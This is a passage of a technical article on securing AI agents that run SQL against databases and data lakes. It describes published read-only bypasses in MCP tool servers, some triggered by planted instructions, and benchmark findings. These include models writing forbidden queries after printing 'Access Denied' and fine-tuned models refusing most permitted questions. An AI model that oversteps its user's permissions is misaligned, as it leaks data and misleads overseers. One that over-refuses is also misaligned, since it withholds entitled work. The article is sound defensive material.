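ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a read-only tool for the MySQL database that relied on a weak text check. The tool rejected a list of forbidden phrases and required the text to start with an approved word, then sent the whole text over a connection that allowed several statements. In *CVE-2026-48774* (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws), Sawicki describes putting a harmless read first and a command to rename a table second. The list of forbidden phrases omitted that second command and several administrative ones.

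The tool reported only that the read had succeeded, although the table now had a different name. Neither an agent nor a person who checked only the answers would have had reason to suspect a problem, so the log of submitted SQL is much more useful here than the log of results.

Sawicki points out that each design choice was understandable by itself. The recommended fix is to turn off multiple statements, parse the SQL and authorize every statement in it, and connect with a database account that can only read. The sources differ on which releases are affected. Sawicki reproduced the flaw in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 and names 4.0.9 as the corrected release, while the description in OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) covers versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 and names 3.0.9. A company running either series should check its version against ProxySQL's own notices.

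### An input that nobody checked

SQL can also enter through a field that isn't meant for SQL. Akamai (2026) reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and found serious flaws in three, including the server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis of large datasets.

The Doris server had more security than many. It verified each user's login token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels and validated queries before running them. But it didn't validate the database name, one of the query tool's five inputs, before putting it in front of the query. Any SQL in that field therefore became part of what the database ran. The validator also checked only the first part of the query.

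Apache issued a patch on December 30, 2025, and PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* lists versions below 0.6.1 as vulnerable. A tool server should check every field the model can fill in. A database name is easy to check because the server can reject any name that isn't on the list of existing databases.

Akamai also found a server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, that checked only whether a query began with SELECT. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could use it without logging in. StarTree, which makes the server, added an optional login, which reduces the number of people who can exploit the weak check but does not change the check.

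### Blocklists with gaps

AWS published three warnings in September 2026 about its tool servers for PostgreSQL and MySQL. In all three cases, a filter failed to recognize some forbidden SQL.

The first, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), concerns an incomplete blocklist in the PostgreSQL server. An outsider could change data in read-only mode by placing SQL in content that a logged-in user's agent would later process. Another write-up, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, works out from the patch what the old list missed. The list blocked the command that changes a session's settings but not a function that does the same thing, because the filter matched whole words and the function's name only contains the forbidden word. Some forbidden names got through in quotation marks. The list also omitted functions that connect from the database server to other machines, possibly including an internal cloud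 service that can give out credentials.

That write-up warns that the settings function could defeat row-level security. An ordinary PostgreSQL account can't do this just by turning off the relevant setting, because querying a protected table then causes an error. The risk is greater where row rules read the user's name from a session setting that the company has failed to lock.

AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a flaw that let SQL run operating system commands on the database's host while the tool server was in its default read-only mode. PostgreSQL can send a query's result to another program, and the filter didn't block this. The attack worked only if the company hosted PostgreSQL itself and connected the agent through an account with permission to run programs on the host, which an agent that answers questions about sales doesn't need.

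The third warning, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), covers the MySQL server. MySQL treats comments inside a statement as spaces. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) explains that the server's filter didn't, so a comment in the middle of a forbidden phrase hid the phrase from the filter. This gave access to commands that read and write files. AWS calls the server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the MySQL account's permissions are the effective boundary.

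AWS has corrected all three flaws, but a blocklist must still cover every way of writing every dangerous command, including any that a later version of the database adds. AWS says the strongest control is a dedicated PostgreSQL role with only the privileges the agent needs. The role should be able to connect, use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and read from them, and its transactions should be read-only by default. It should never be an administrator's account, which can bypass row-level security, read stored credentials and disconnect other users. AWS still recommends keeping the blocklist as a second layer. *Security and guardrails*, from the database company Exasol, also says that the database user's permissions determine what the assistant can do.

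The role also fails safely when someone forgets a step. Tiger Data notes that its new read-only roles can log in but can't read any table until an administrator grants access. If the administrator forgets, the agent gets an error on every query, so somebody soon notices the mistake.

### A parser that skipped part of the query

Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source tool server, has a restricted mode that checks function names in the parsed SQL, which is better than searching the text. But according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), the server didn't check function names in the FROM clause, the part of a query that usually names the tables. PostgreSQL also allows functions there, since they can return rows as a table does. A query could use one to read files on the database server.

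VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with the discovery and rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10. The demonstrated attack leaked data without changing any, but the same gap would let through other functions that the check was supposed to stop. As of December 3, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) listed no corrected version and no evidence of exploitation.

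A database role with minimal privileges would have prevented the file access here, because PostgreSQL reserves those functions for administrators and accounts with a special permission. The parser needs to examine every place where SQL allows a function and reject any structure it can't examine. Even then, developers have to update it as the database's syntax grows.

### What one query leaves behind for the next

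Opening a database connection takes time, so many tool servers keep a pool of open ones and reuse them. Settings that one query changes can then affect the next, even if it comes from a different user.

Datadog demonstrated this with Anthropic's server. After ending the read-only transaction, the researchers changed the session's query time limit to one millisecond. Later queries on the same connection, whoever sent them, failed unless they finished within that limit. By default, the pool discarded a connection only after it had been idle for 10 seconds, so the setting could last a long time on a busy server. A restricted role doesn't fix this, because an account can change many of its own session's settings without write permission.

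The ProxySQL flaw also made the next query fail, because the tool read only the first result and returned the connection to the pool with other results still unread.

Suppose the retailer's agent uses a shared account, and the tool server records the analyst's name in a session setting that the row rules check. If the northern analyst's name stays on the connection, the southern analyst's next query may return northern rows, which would be worse than an error. Vivek, whose company sells dashboards for SQL databases, says this kind of leftover setting is the most common mistake the company sees in systems that keep customers' data apart. To prevent it, the tool server should set the name for one transaction only and run the query inside that transaction. The row rules should also return no rows when the name is missing, in case the SQL ends the transaction early.

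A connection can also apply outdated access rules without anyone tampering with it. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* describes a flaw in which a session could keep applying old row-level rules after an administrator changed a user's role, possibly until the connection closed. If an analyst lost access to the northern data on Monday, a pool that kept its connections open all week could have let the analyst keep reading it. PostgreSQL has fixed the flaw.

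The simplest protection is to close the session after each call, as the patched version of Anthropic's server does. The added delay is hardly noticeable next to a lake query that takes several seconds. Athena and BigQuery handle each query as a separate request by default, so less carries over from one query to the next. A long-running Spark session can keep settings and temporary views, so users with different permissions shouldn't share one.

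### Bugs underneath the role

The database engine enforces a read-only role, so a bug in the engine can defeat it. In November 2026, Zheng Yu of the security company Depthfirst published attacks in which accounts that couldn't read any of an application's tables ran code on the database server. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reports that the attacks worked against PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse, an analytics database. Another attack, against Oracle's database, didn't require an account.

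Yu argues that SQL permissions control access to tables, but every query also passes through a large amount of engine code that reads, plans and executes it. A memory error in that code can give an attacker control of the server, after which table permissions hardly matter. In PostgreSQL, Yu was able to trigger the bug with the right to create temporary tables, which accounts have by default. The vendors have fixed all the flaws, and nobody has reported a real attack that used them.

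PostgreSQL had fixed another bug in August that let a database user run code on the host, as PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16239* (2026) records. MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL, had a simpler fault. It failed to check whether users had permission to save the results of certain SELECT statements to a file, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44173*. NVD's *CVE-2026-44173*, the US government's entry for the flaw, lists several affected release series, including versions from 10.6.1 until the fix in 10.6.26.

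A role is still useful despite these bugs, because getting past a well-configured one takes a flaw in the engine or a function that runs with another user's permissions, whereas an unusual spelling may be enough to get past a text check. Because of the bugs, the company should install database updates promptly and withdraw the right to create temporary tables if the agent doesn't need it. It should also keep unrelated passwords and storage keys off the database server.

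### Engines that must write in order to read

On a data lake, even a proper read-only role may need to write something. Athena saves query results as files in cloud storage, so the account running the query normally needs permission to write to the results folder. BigQuery puts results in a temporary table and keeps them for about a day. If an administrator removed every write permission from the retailer's Athena account, the agent might no longer be able to answer questions.

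A plain SELECT can corrupt an older, Hive-style lake table if the engine saves the results in the table's folder, because the engine treats every file there as part of the table. If Athena saved a query's results in the folder for `orders`, the next query might read them as extra orders or fail because the columns didn't match. Iceberg tables avoid this problem because their metadata lists which files belong to the table.

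Result files can also expose data. The engine applies row filters and masks before it saves a result, but not when someone opens the saved file. Lake Formation's permissions don't cover Athena's result files, so a southern analyst with access to the storage folder could open the northern analyst's results.

The retailer should therefore give the agent a separate results folder, well away from any table, and let the agent's account write only to that folder. In Athena, an administrator can set the results location for a workgroup, which is a group of users and queries with common settings, and make Athena ignore any other location in the request. Only the agent's account and a few administrators should be able to read the folder, and a storage rule can delete the files after a day or two. If people with different permissions share the agent, the retailer should use separate folders, or at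 least ensure that the tool server never gives anyone a link to someone else's results. Athena can also keep results in storage that AWS manages and delete them after 24 hours, so that the account needs no results folder.

In BigQuery, a program can send an ordinary SELECT and, in a separate part of the request, name a permanent table to receive the result. Checking the SQL with a parser would not catch this write. The tool server should set the destination itself, with no option for the model to specify one, and the agent's account should not have permission to write to permanent tables.

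Lake engines also have commands that read data and save it elsewhere. For example, Athena, BigQuery, Snowflake, Trino and Spark can all create a new table from a query. The original table doesn't change, but its row rules and masks may not cover the copy. Denying the agent permission to create tables in the catalog prevents this.

Export commands save the result as files, sometimes at an address given in the query. Storage permissions are the main way to restrict where those files go. On AWS, the company can let the agent's account write only to the results folder. On Google Cloud, the owner of a storage bucket decides who may write to it, so an outsider could give the agent's account write access to their own bucket. A company with sensitive data on Google Cloud therefore also needs a service perimeter, which blocks transfers to projects outside the company.

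Snowflake gives every user a personal storage area by default, and a user who can read a table may be able to export its rows there. An administrator can turn off exports to these internal areas. A separate setting blocks exports to cloud addresses written directly into the query. That setting is probably more important for an agent, because a planted message could supply the address.

External functions run code outside the query engine. Athena can call functions on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, and BigQuery and Snowflake have similar features. The engine sends values from the query to the function, which can write anywhere its own account can. An external function can therefore change data or send data the agent has read to someone else. The agent's account should be allowed to call only the external functions that its job requires and that someone has reviewed.

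The controls differ between engines. Trino has a read-only setting for Hive tables that blocks changes to data and table definitions. Open-source Spark doesn't check table permissions by default, so the company has to add software that does or rely on file credentials. DuckDB, a small engine that can read lake files from a laptop, can also load extra code and attach other databases. According to its documentation, DuckDB MCP, an extension that gives agents access to the engine, keeps these abilities and changes to settings off unless the user enables them, even if the tool for running write commands is on. The documentation also recommends opening the database as read-only for analysis. That protects the database file but doesn't by itself stop DuckDB from exporting data to another file.

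The retailer's sales agent on Athena then has an account that can read the permitted part of `orders` and `customers`, run queries in one workgroup and save results in one folder. An administrator should test the account by connecting to it without the tool server, whose filters could hide a mistake in the permissions. Attempts to change a test table, create a new one, export to another folder and call an external function should all fail. It's worth repeating the test after any change to the grants, because one added permission can remove these limits while the agent still answers questions normally.

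## Does the model itself keep to its user's permissions?

A company can also put the user's permissions in the prompt and tell the model to refuse any question that needs other data. This instruction may be the only protection if the tool server uses one broad account. If the engine enforces the permissions, a model that ignores them can't read anything extra, but it can still waste time on queries that the engine will reject, or answer a different question from the one the analyst asked.

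### How to measure compliance

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested 13 models on this task. It started from three public collections of databases and questions, in which experts wrote a correct query for every question. Spider is the easiest, BIRD has larger databases from real professions, and LiveSQLBench imitates company systems and includes requests to change data.

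A language model generated the roles. For each database, it inferred what kind of organization would use the data, proposed jobs such as sales analyst, and selected the columns each job needed. Automatic checks rejected sets of roles that were too similar or too restrictive. Four people with database experience then reviewed each set, and at least three had to approve it. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed on the first attempt, 16 passed after the model revised them, and the reviewers corrected the other nine themselves. Fei and Yang also gave each database two or three "data operator" roles, which have broad access with random gaps.

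The result is 21,502 pairs of a role and a question. For each pair, the model sees the question, the schema and the role's permissions. A program lists the columns that the correct query uses. The model should answer if the role may use all of them and refuse otherwise.

Suppose a model gets ten questions, of which it should answer six and refuse four. Of the six, it answers three correctly with permitted columns, gets one wrong, uses a forbidden column for another and refuses the last. Of the other four, it refuses two and writes SQL for two.

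| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Questions where the model wrote SQL that used forbidden data or should have refused, as a share of all questions | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Over-refusal rate | Allowed questions that the model refused, as a share of all questions | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Safe-EX | Allowed questions that the model answered correctly and within its permissions, as a share of allowed questions | 3 of 6, or 50% |

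### How the models did

The table gives results for two leading commercial models of 2025 and for Snowflake-R1-7B, a small open model trained specifically to write SQL. Each cell lists results for Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, in that order.

| Model | Violation rate | Over-refusal rate | Safe-EX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 10.5% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 0.7% / 4.5% | 67.6% / 59.3% / 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 7.7% / 13.3% | 3.0% / 1.8% / 8.6% | 80.5% / 64.7% / 18.4% |
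| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% / 65.1% / 82.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 76.3% / 61.2% / 10.9% |

These rates depend heavily on the share of questions that call for a refusal, which is 47% of the pairs in Spider, 65% in BIRD and 76% in LiveSQLBench. A model that never refuses therefore has a violation rate of at least 65% on BIRD, so Snowflake-R1-7B was refusing almost nothing. GPT-5's 10.5% means it may have failed to refuse as many as one in six of the questions it should have refused.

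Skill at SQL didn't ensure that a model followed its user's permissions. On BIRD, Snowflake-R1-7B answered slightly more of the allowed questions correctly than GPT-5 did. But Fei and Yang found that Snowflake-R1-7B often concluded correctly in its written reasoning that it should deny a request, then produced a query anyway.

Violations were more common when the correct query joined more tables. Fei and Yang attribute this to the harder reasoning that joins require. But a query with more joins usually needs more columns, so the role is more likely to lack access to one of them, and the model must refuse more questions.

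BIRD's difficulty ratings suggest that this accounts for much of the rise, at least for the better models. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the hardest. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B almost never refuses, so its violation rate, which rose from 61% to 81%, is roughly the share of questions that called for a refusal. Dividing GPT-5's rate by that share estimates how often it failed to refuse when it should have, which was about 15% of the time on simple questions and 16% on the hardest. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2-Coder gives 72% and 86%, so that model did get worse at refusing.

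### Most violations are not leaks

The benchmark counts a violation whenever the model writes SQL for a question it should have refused, even if the SQL uses only permitted columns. Suppose a user's role gives access to customers' names and orders but not their spending, and the user asks for the ten biggest spenders. The model might rank customers by number of orders instead. This reveals nothing forbidden, but the user may mistake frequent buyers for big spenders.

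GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, committed about 194 violations per run of 1,534 questions on BIRD. In about 126 of these, it used only permitted columns. It tried to read a forbidden column about 69 times, or on 4.5% of all questions.

For a company that relies on the model alone, the 4.5% is the better measure of the risk of a leak. An engine that enforces the rules will block those 69 queries and run the other 126, which break no rule an engine can check. Most of GPT-5-mini's violations returned a wrong result. A few of the substitutes may have been legitimate, since Fei and Yang judge what a question needs from a single correct query. They count a violation even when a model reaches the right answer through other, permitted columns.

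### Hiding the forbidden columns

One remedy is to leave forbidden columns out of the schema given to the model. Fei and Yang tried this on BIRD, and the results varied widely by model.

Removing forbidden columns from the schema cut DeepSeek-V3.2-Coder's attempts to read them from about 495 to 245 per run, and its violation rate from 49.9% to 40.1%. The remaining attempts were on real columns that the schema no longer mentioned. Names such as `email` are easy to guess, and the model may also have seen this public benchmark in training.

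GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% when forbidden columns were hidden from the schema. It made about twice as many attempts to read forbidden columns and wrote twice as many queries that used permitted columns when it should have refused. This is probably because a full schema lets the model compare the columns a question needs with the user's permissions. If the schema includes a column called `total_spent` that isn't on the user's list, the model can infer that the question needs forbidden data. If the column is hidden, nothing in the schema shows that the data exists, so the model looks for a substitute or guesses a name.

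Hiding a table or column name is still worthwhile when the name itself is confidential, as with a table of planned layoffs. For most columns, it seems better to show the name and mark the column as forbidden.

### Training a model to refuse

Fei and Yang also fine-tuned two open models, training them further on examples from Spider that included both correct answers and correct refusals. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

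| Test | Violation rate, before and after | Over-refusal rate, before and after | Safe-EX, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 36.9% → 4.3% | 0.5% → 19.9% | 68.7% → 49.5% |
| BIRD | 56.2% → 9.1% | 0.1% → 12.1% | 45.1% → 31.6% |
| LiveSQLBench | 59.4% → 9.4% | 1.1% → 15.8% | 10.5% → 3.5% |

Violations fell sharply, but largely because the model refused far more questions of every kind. Only about 24% of the LiveSQLBench pairs are allowed, so an over-refusal rate of 15.8% of all pairs means the model refused roughly two-thirds of the questions it should have answered. At the retailer, an analyst refused that often would probably stop using the agent or ask a colleague with wider access to run the query.

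Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning but proved unreliable. The examples raised one model's overall compliance score on LiveSQLBench, lowered another's by almost six points, and made little difference to GPT-5-mini.

### A second model as a checker

A company could instead have one model write the SQL and another check it against the permissions before it runs. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with a single model that decides whether a request is allowed and writes the SQL in one step. They also used Spider and BIRD databases, with four roles for each, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. In the two-step version, the model that wrote the SQL was not given the permissions, and GPT-4o-mini checked its work.

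The table gives their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A score falls when a system wrongly permits or wrongly refuses access.

| Model that wrote the SQL | Spider, alone | Spider, with checker | BIRD, alone | BIRD, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

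Adding a checker helped all four models that Klisura and colleagues tested when the prompts had no examples, but GPT-4o-mini did worse with a checker when its prompt included examples. The results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that checking consistently helps. Mistral 7B's large gain mostly reflects GPT-4o-mini's checking. When Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, the score on Spider was only 0.67.

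The checker also made more errors when the list of permissions was long. On BIRD, it wrongly let through 5.5% of queries when the list averaged about 2,700 characters, and 33.0% when it averaged about 22,700. For GPT-4o-mini deciding alone, with examples, the rate rose from 12.8% to 19.2%. A lake with thousands of tables could easily have a longer list than any in this test. The tool server could shorten the list by giving the checker only the permissions for tables that appear in the query.

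*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports a similar decline when language models checked 13 queries against 1 to 32 simple rules, such as a maximum average quantity. The test was hard because the models saw only the first 100 rows of each result, so they couldn't always have calculated the average. Still, it supports Summers' argument that such checks belong in the database, where the same query always gets the same verdict.

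Klisura and colleagues found that smaller models such as Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. A tool server that only looks for SQL in the model's reply would run that query.

### An ordinary program as a checker

A parser can list the columns a query uses and compare them with the user's permissions, without a language model. The researchers graded the models this way.

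In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) tested such a program with newer models and more detailed rules, which depend on how a query uses a column. For example, a user might be allowed to see the average salary but not individual salaries.

When the permission rules were only in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 broke them on 20.4% of questions in a version of Spider and 17.8% in a version of BIRD. The rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0% when a program checked each query, reported the misused column to the model, and let it try again up to three times. A tool server can refuse to run any query that still fails the check.

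The feedback also let the model fix about half of the queries that had broken a rule. As a result, it produced a working query within the rules for 68.4% of the Spider questions, up from 58.2%. This took about a third more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

The two-step method worked much less well when Miyamoto and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B check its own queries. Its violations on the Spider questions fell from 30.7% to 13.0%, but the share of questions with a working, permitted query also fell, from 50.1% to 28.1%. The model tended to overlook mistakes it had made when writing the SQL, and it had no way to correct the ones it did find.

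The researchers' own system, PCC-SQL, prevents these violations while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. Wherever a column name belongs, PCC-SQL removes the forbidden columns from the list, and if no permitted column remains, it refuses. This eliminated violations for all three open models in the experiment.

PCC-SQL handles only fairly simple SQL, and it needs direct access to the candidate list, which companies that use a model such as Claude through an API don't have. It can also push a model toward a permitted query that answers the wrong question. On the Spider questions it was allowed to answer, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 47.2% right with PCC-SQL and 58.8% with the rules in its prompt.

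### What the tests leave out

The main benchmark restricts columns and operations but not rows, although a row rule distinguishes the northern analyst's access from the southern analyst's. Fei and Yang ran a small trial with row rules, using 298 pairs from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.2% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2.8%, rates similar to or lower than those on the rest of Spider. But they wrongly refused 9.2% and 9.9% respectively, several times their rates on the rest of Spider. This suggests that row rules make strong models overcautious, though five databases provide limited evidence.

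Fei and Yang also leave out inference, such as working out a forbidden salary from permitted columns for hourly wage and hours worked. Their questions are ordinary requests from people who aren't trying to get around the rules, and none of the data contains planted instructions. The violation rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave under attack.

Each test question also stands alone, whereas an analyst may work with an agent for hours. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) lists forgotten rules among the weaknesses of data agents. After a long session, an agent may do something its initial instructions prohibited. Repeating the permissions with every question would probably help.

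The permissions in these tests are also clear and complete. Klisura and colleagues point out that real permissions often overlap or contradict each other, and that they change as people switch jobs or fill in for coworkers.

The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. A company can measure how often its own agent makes them by pairing a few hundred real questions with its actual roles and using a parser to check the SQL.

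### What compliance is good for when the engine enforces the rules

Even a violation rate of 1% would be too high if the model were the only protection. An agent may run a dozen queries for one question, and a user can rephrase a refused question and try again. Fei and Yang say that a dependable system needs fixed access rules outside the model.

With those rules in place, giving the model information about the user's permissions can save work. Weng, Liu and colleagues built *BridgeScope*, a set of database tools that marks each table in the schema as open or closed to the current user. It gives the model only the tools that the user's permissions allow, so an agent working for someone with read-only access has no tool for writing. A separate program checks every query before it reaches the database, which still applies its own rules.

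They compared this with a standard PostgreSQL tool server, using GPT-4o and Claude 4. When the user lacked the necessary permissions, the agents stopped sooner than with the standard server, making 23% to 71% fewer model calls and using 30% to 82% fewer tokens. The largest reductions came when a user with read-only access asked for a change. For questions about forbidden tables, the case most relevant to a read-only agent, both models used about 30% fewer tokens. Permitted tasks used about the same resources in both setups.

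The other benefit is a clearer refusal. A permission error from the engine may name a table the analyst has never heard of. A model that knows the permissions can explain that the analyst's role doesn't have access to customer spending, and offer a ranking by number of orders instead. The benchmark counts the same substitution as a violation, but here the analyst knows about it and can turn it down.

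Some questions are only partly allowed, such as a comparison of northern and southern sales. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) lists three options: refuse the whole question, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask the user to narrow the question. The second is probably the most useful for the northern analyst, who would get the northern total and a note that southern sales are off limits.

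The model also needs information about masks, because the engine returns masked values without an error. If the retailer's mask replaces every email address with the same text, a query that counts distinct addresses will return 1, and a model without this information may report that the retailer has one customer.

The model can also be less cautious when the engine enforces permissions. The engine can stop a forbidden query, usually before it reads any data, but it can't correct a mistaken refusal by the model, which sends it no query. The retailer should therefore tell its agent to try a query when it is unsure whether the analyst may see the data, and to tell the analyst whenever it substitutes one column for another.

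## How are the size and cost of generated queries limited?

The retailer's access rules let the northern analyst's agent add up northern sales for any period, but they don't stop it from reading 1,000 days of orders to answer a question about seven days. A company therefore needs separate limits on how much data a query reads, how long it runs and the total cost of all queries. Some limits stop a query before it costs anything, while others take effect only after the company has paid for part of it.

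### What decides how much a query reads

Column storage lets an engine skip columns that a query doesn't need. AWS's *Amazon Athena* gives the example of a 3 TB text table with four equal-sized columns, at a price of $5 per TB read. A query that needs one column costs $15, because the engine must read the whole file. Compressing the file to a third of its size cuts this to $5. Storing the compressed data in Parquet, so that the engine reads only that column, cuts it to $1.25.

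Partitioning a table by date lets the engine skip the days that a query's date filter excludes. According to Trino (2023), skipping partitions and files can cut the running time of a query with a narrow date filter from hours to seconds, depending on the table's size.

The filter has to match the partitions, though. Dremio, which sells a query engine for data lakes, describes an older Hive-style table partitioned by separate year, month and day columns. If a query filters on the `order_date` column instead, the engine reads every partition, because the table doesn't record how that column relates to the other three. A model could easily make this mistake, and it would be noticeable only in the bill, because the answer would still be right. Iceberg tables record the relationship, so the engine can skip partitions for other days automatically.

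A LIMIT clause sets the maximum number of rows that a query returns, but it often doesn't reduce the number it reads. To list the ten stores with the highest sales, an engine must first add up the sales of every store. Some engines can stop early if the query asks for any ten rows, but BigQuery charges for the data in the selected columns even with a LIMIT, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*. The exception is a clustered table, in which BigQuery groups similar rows into blocks and can stop once it has read enough blocks.

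Agents often look at a few sample rows before they write a query. The schema tool that Eizaguirre and colleagues built gets its samples with a query that selects every column. On BigQuery, using such a query to get ten rows of `orders` could cost as much as reading the whole 5 TiB table. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* recommends the free table preview, which programs can also use. An administrator could instead put a few made-up rows in the table's description, which would also keep real data out of the model's context.

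### What the retailer's queries cost

BigQuery's standard price is $6.25 per TiB, and the first TiB each month is free. Suppose the retailer keeps `orders` in BigQuery and caps each query at 20 GiB. The table ignores the free allowance.

| Query on `orders` | Bytes scanned | Price | Under a 20 GiB cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns, 7 days | 3.58 GiB | $0.02 | Runs |
| All columns, 7 days | 35.84 GiB | $0.22 | BigQuery refuses it |
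| Two columns, 90 days | 46.08 GiB | $0.28 | BigQuery refuses it |
| Two columns, all days | 512 GiB | $3.13 | BigQuery refuses it |
| All columns, all days | 5 TiB | $31.25 | BigQuery refuses it |

Column permissions also limit the cost. The retailer's sales agent can read only four of the 20 columns, so one full scan of those four would read 1 TiB and cost $6.25.

Most of these amounts are small. Even if 40 people in the northern office each asked for last week's sales and the engine reused none of the answers, the total would be 88 cents. The larger risk is an agent that runs many queries. A query that reads exactly 20 GiB costs about 12 cents:

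$$\frac{20}{1024}\ \text{TiB} \times \$6.25 \approx \$0.12$$

A thousand such queries cost about $122. An agent that runs a dozen queries per question could reach that total in about 80 questions without exceeding the cap.

### Caps on a single query

The four engines differ in what they can limit and when the limit takes effect.

| Engine | Main limit on one query | When it acts | Limit on total use |
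|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | Bytes billed | Before the query runs | Daily quotas that block further queries |
| Athena | Bytes scanned | While the query runs | Alerts, which block nothing by themselves |
| Trino | Bytes scanned | While the query runs | A scanning allowance, after which new queries wait |
| Snowflake | Running time | While the query runs | A spending quota that can suspend the machines |

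BigQuery can estimate the cost of a query without running it. This free check, called a dry run, validates the SQL and returns the number of bytes BigQuery expects to read. The estimate doesn't block the query by itself, so the tool server has to compare it with a limit or show it to someone who can decide whether to run the query.

With the "maximum bytes billed" setting, BigQuery compares the estimated bytes a query will be billed for with a maximum. If the estimate is higher, the query fails and the company pays nothing. The setting is part of each request, so the tool server should fill it in and give the model no way to change it.

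The estimate can be too high for clustered tables. If the retailer clustered `orders` by region, a query for northern sales might skip most of the other regions' blocks, but the estimate could still include them. BigQuery might then reject a query that would have stayed under the cap.

In Athena, the administrator sets a limit on how much data each query in a workgroup can read, from 10 MB to 7 million TB. According to AWS's *Configure per-query and per-workgroup data usage controls*, Athena cancels a query that exceeds the limit but still charges for it. In an example from AWS, a query that hits a 1 GB limit costs as much as a finished query that read 1 GB.

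With a 20 GiB cap, Athena would stop the query for all columns of one week before it finished and charge about 11 cents, and the analyst would get no answer. If the agent retried the same query, Athena would charge for it again. A canceled query can also leave partial results in the results folder. Athena doesn't delete them, so the retailer's rule for deleting old result files has to cover them too.

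Trino also stops a query while it is running if it exceeds the limit on bytes scanned. Trino's *Query management properties* lists no default for this limit, so scans are uncapped unless a company sets one. Trino is free software and has no price per byte, but a stopped query has already used time on the company's machines.

### Compulsory date filters

An engine can refuse any query that doesn't filter on a table's partitions. BigQuery offers this as an option for each table. In Trino, the rule is off by default, and Trino's *Iceberg connector* describes how an administrator can turn it on for chosen schemas.

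This rule works well against a forgotten date filter and against the Hive mistake Dremio describes, a date filter on the wrong column. It does little about a filter that is too wide, since a query for all orders since the first day of trading satisfies the rule and still reads the whole table. The rule also doesn't limit the columns a query reads.

Amazon EMR, a service for running data software on groups of machines, has a strict mode for Trino and its relative Presto that can require partition filters and restrict other resource-intensive operations. AWS's *Activating Presto strict mode* warns that this mode sometimes rejects short queries that use few resources, such as those on small tables. The retailer should therefore require a date filter on `orders` but exempt small tables.

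### Timeouts

A timeout limits how long a query runs, but running time is a poor guide to how much data the query reads. Eizaguirre and colleagues measured this with a query from TPC-H, a standard database test with adjustable data size. When they increased the data 100-fold on the same group of machines, the query took only 13.3 times as long. If the bill depends on bytes scanned, a small increase in running time can therefore come with a large increase in price.

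On BigQuery, a timeout may not save money. Google Cloud warns that canceling a running query can cost up to the full price of letting it finish. A one-minute timeout on the tool server shortens the analyst's wait, but may still incur the full charge for a query that returns no result.

The default timeouts are too long to limit an agent's queries effectively. Trino lets a query run for 100 days, and its *Resource management properties* lists a separate default limit of a billion days of processor time. Snowflake's default timeout is two days, BigQuery's limit is six hours, and Athena's default is 30 minutes. Trino also cancels a query if the program that sent it doesn't contact it for five minutes, which helps when a tool server crashes.

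An administrator can shorten either of two Trino timeouts. One runs from when the query arrives and includes time spent in a queue, so on a busy day it could end a query before it starts executing. The other counts only execution time and is usually the better choice for an agent.

Timeouts are more useful when the company pays for computing time. Snowflake charges mainly for the time that a virtual warehouse (a group of machines that runs queries) is on. BigQuery has a similar option called capacity pricing, under which the company sets the maximum computing power its queries may use. This caps the bill, but once queries reach the maximum, one agent's huge query slows down everyone else's.

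### Limits on concurrent queries and rows

A concurrency limit caps how many queries can run at once. Trino administrators set it through resource groups, which give each group of users or applications its own allowances. Extra queries wait in a queue, and Trino rejects new ones when the queue is full.

A concurrency limit protects other users from an agent that sends 50 queries at once, but it doesn't limit the total number or cost of queries. Suppose the retailer's agent gets stuck in a loop on BigQuery and runs one query at a time, each taking ten seconds and reading 20 GiB. It would run 8,640 queries in a day and spend about $1,055 without exceeding a concurrency limit of one.

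A row cap limits how much of a result reaches the model. This keeps large results from filling the model's context and reduces the number of customer records that one carelessly written query can put into a chat. The cap has little effect on the cost of the scan, because a query can scan five years of sales and return a single row with the total.

### A budget for each user or agent

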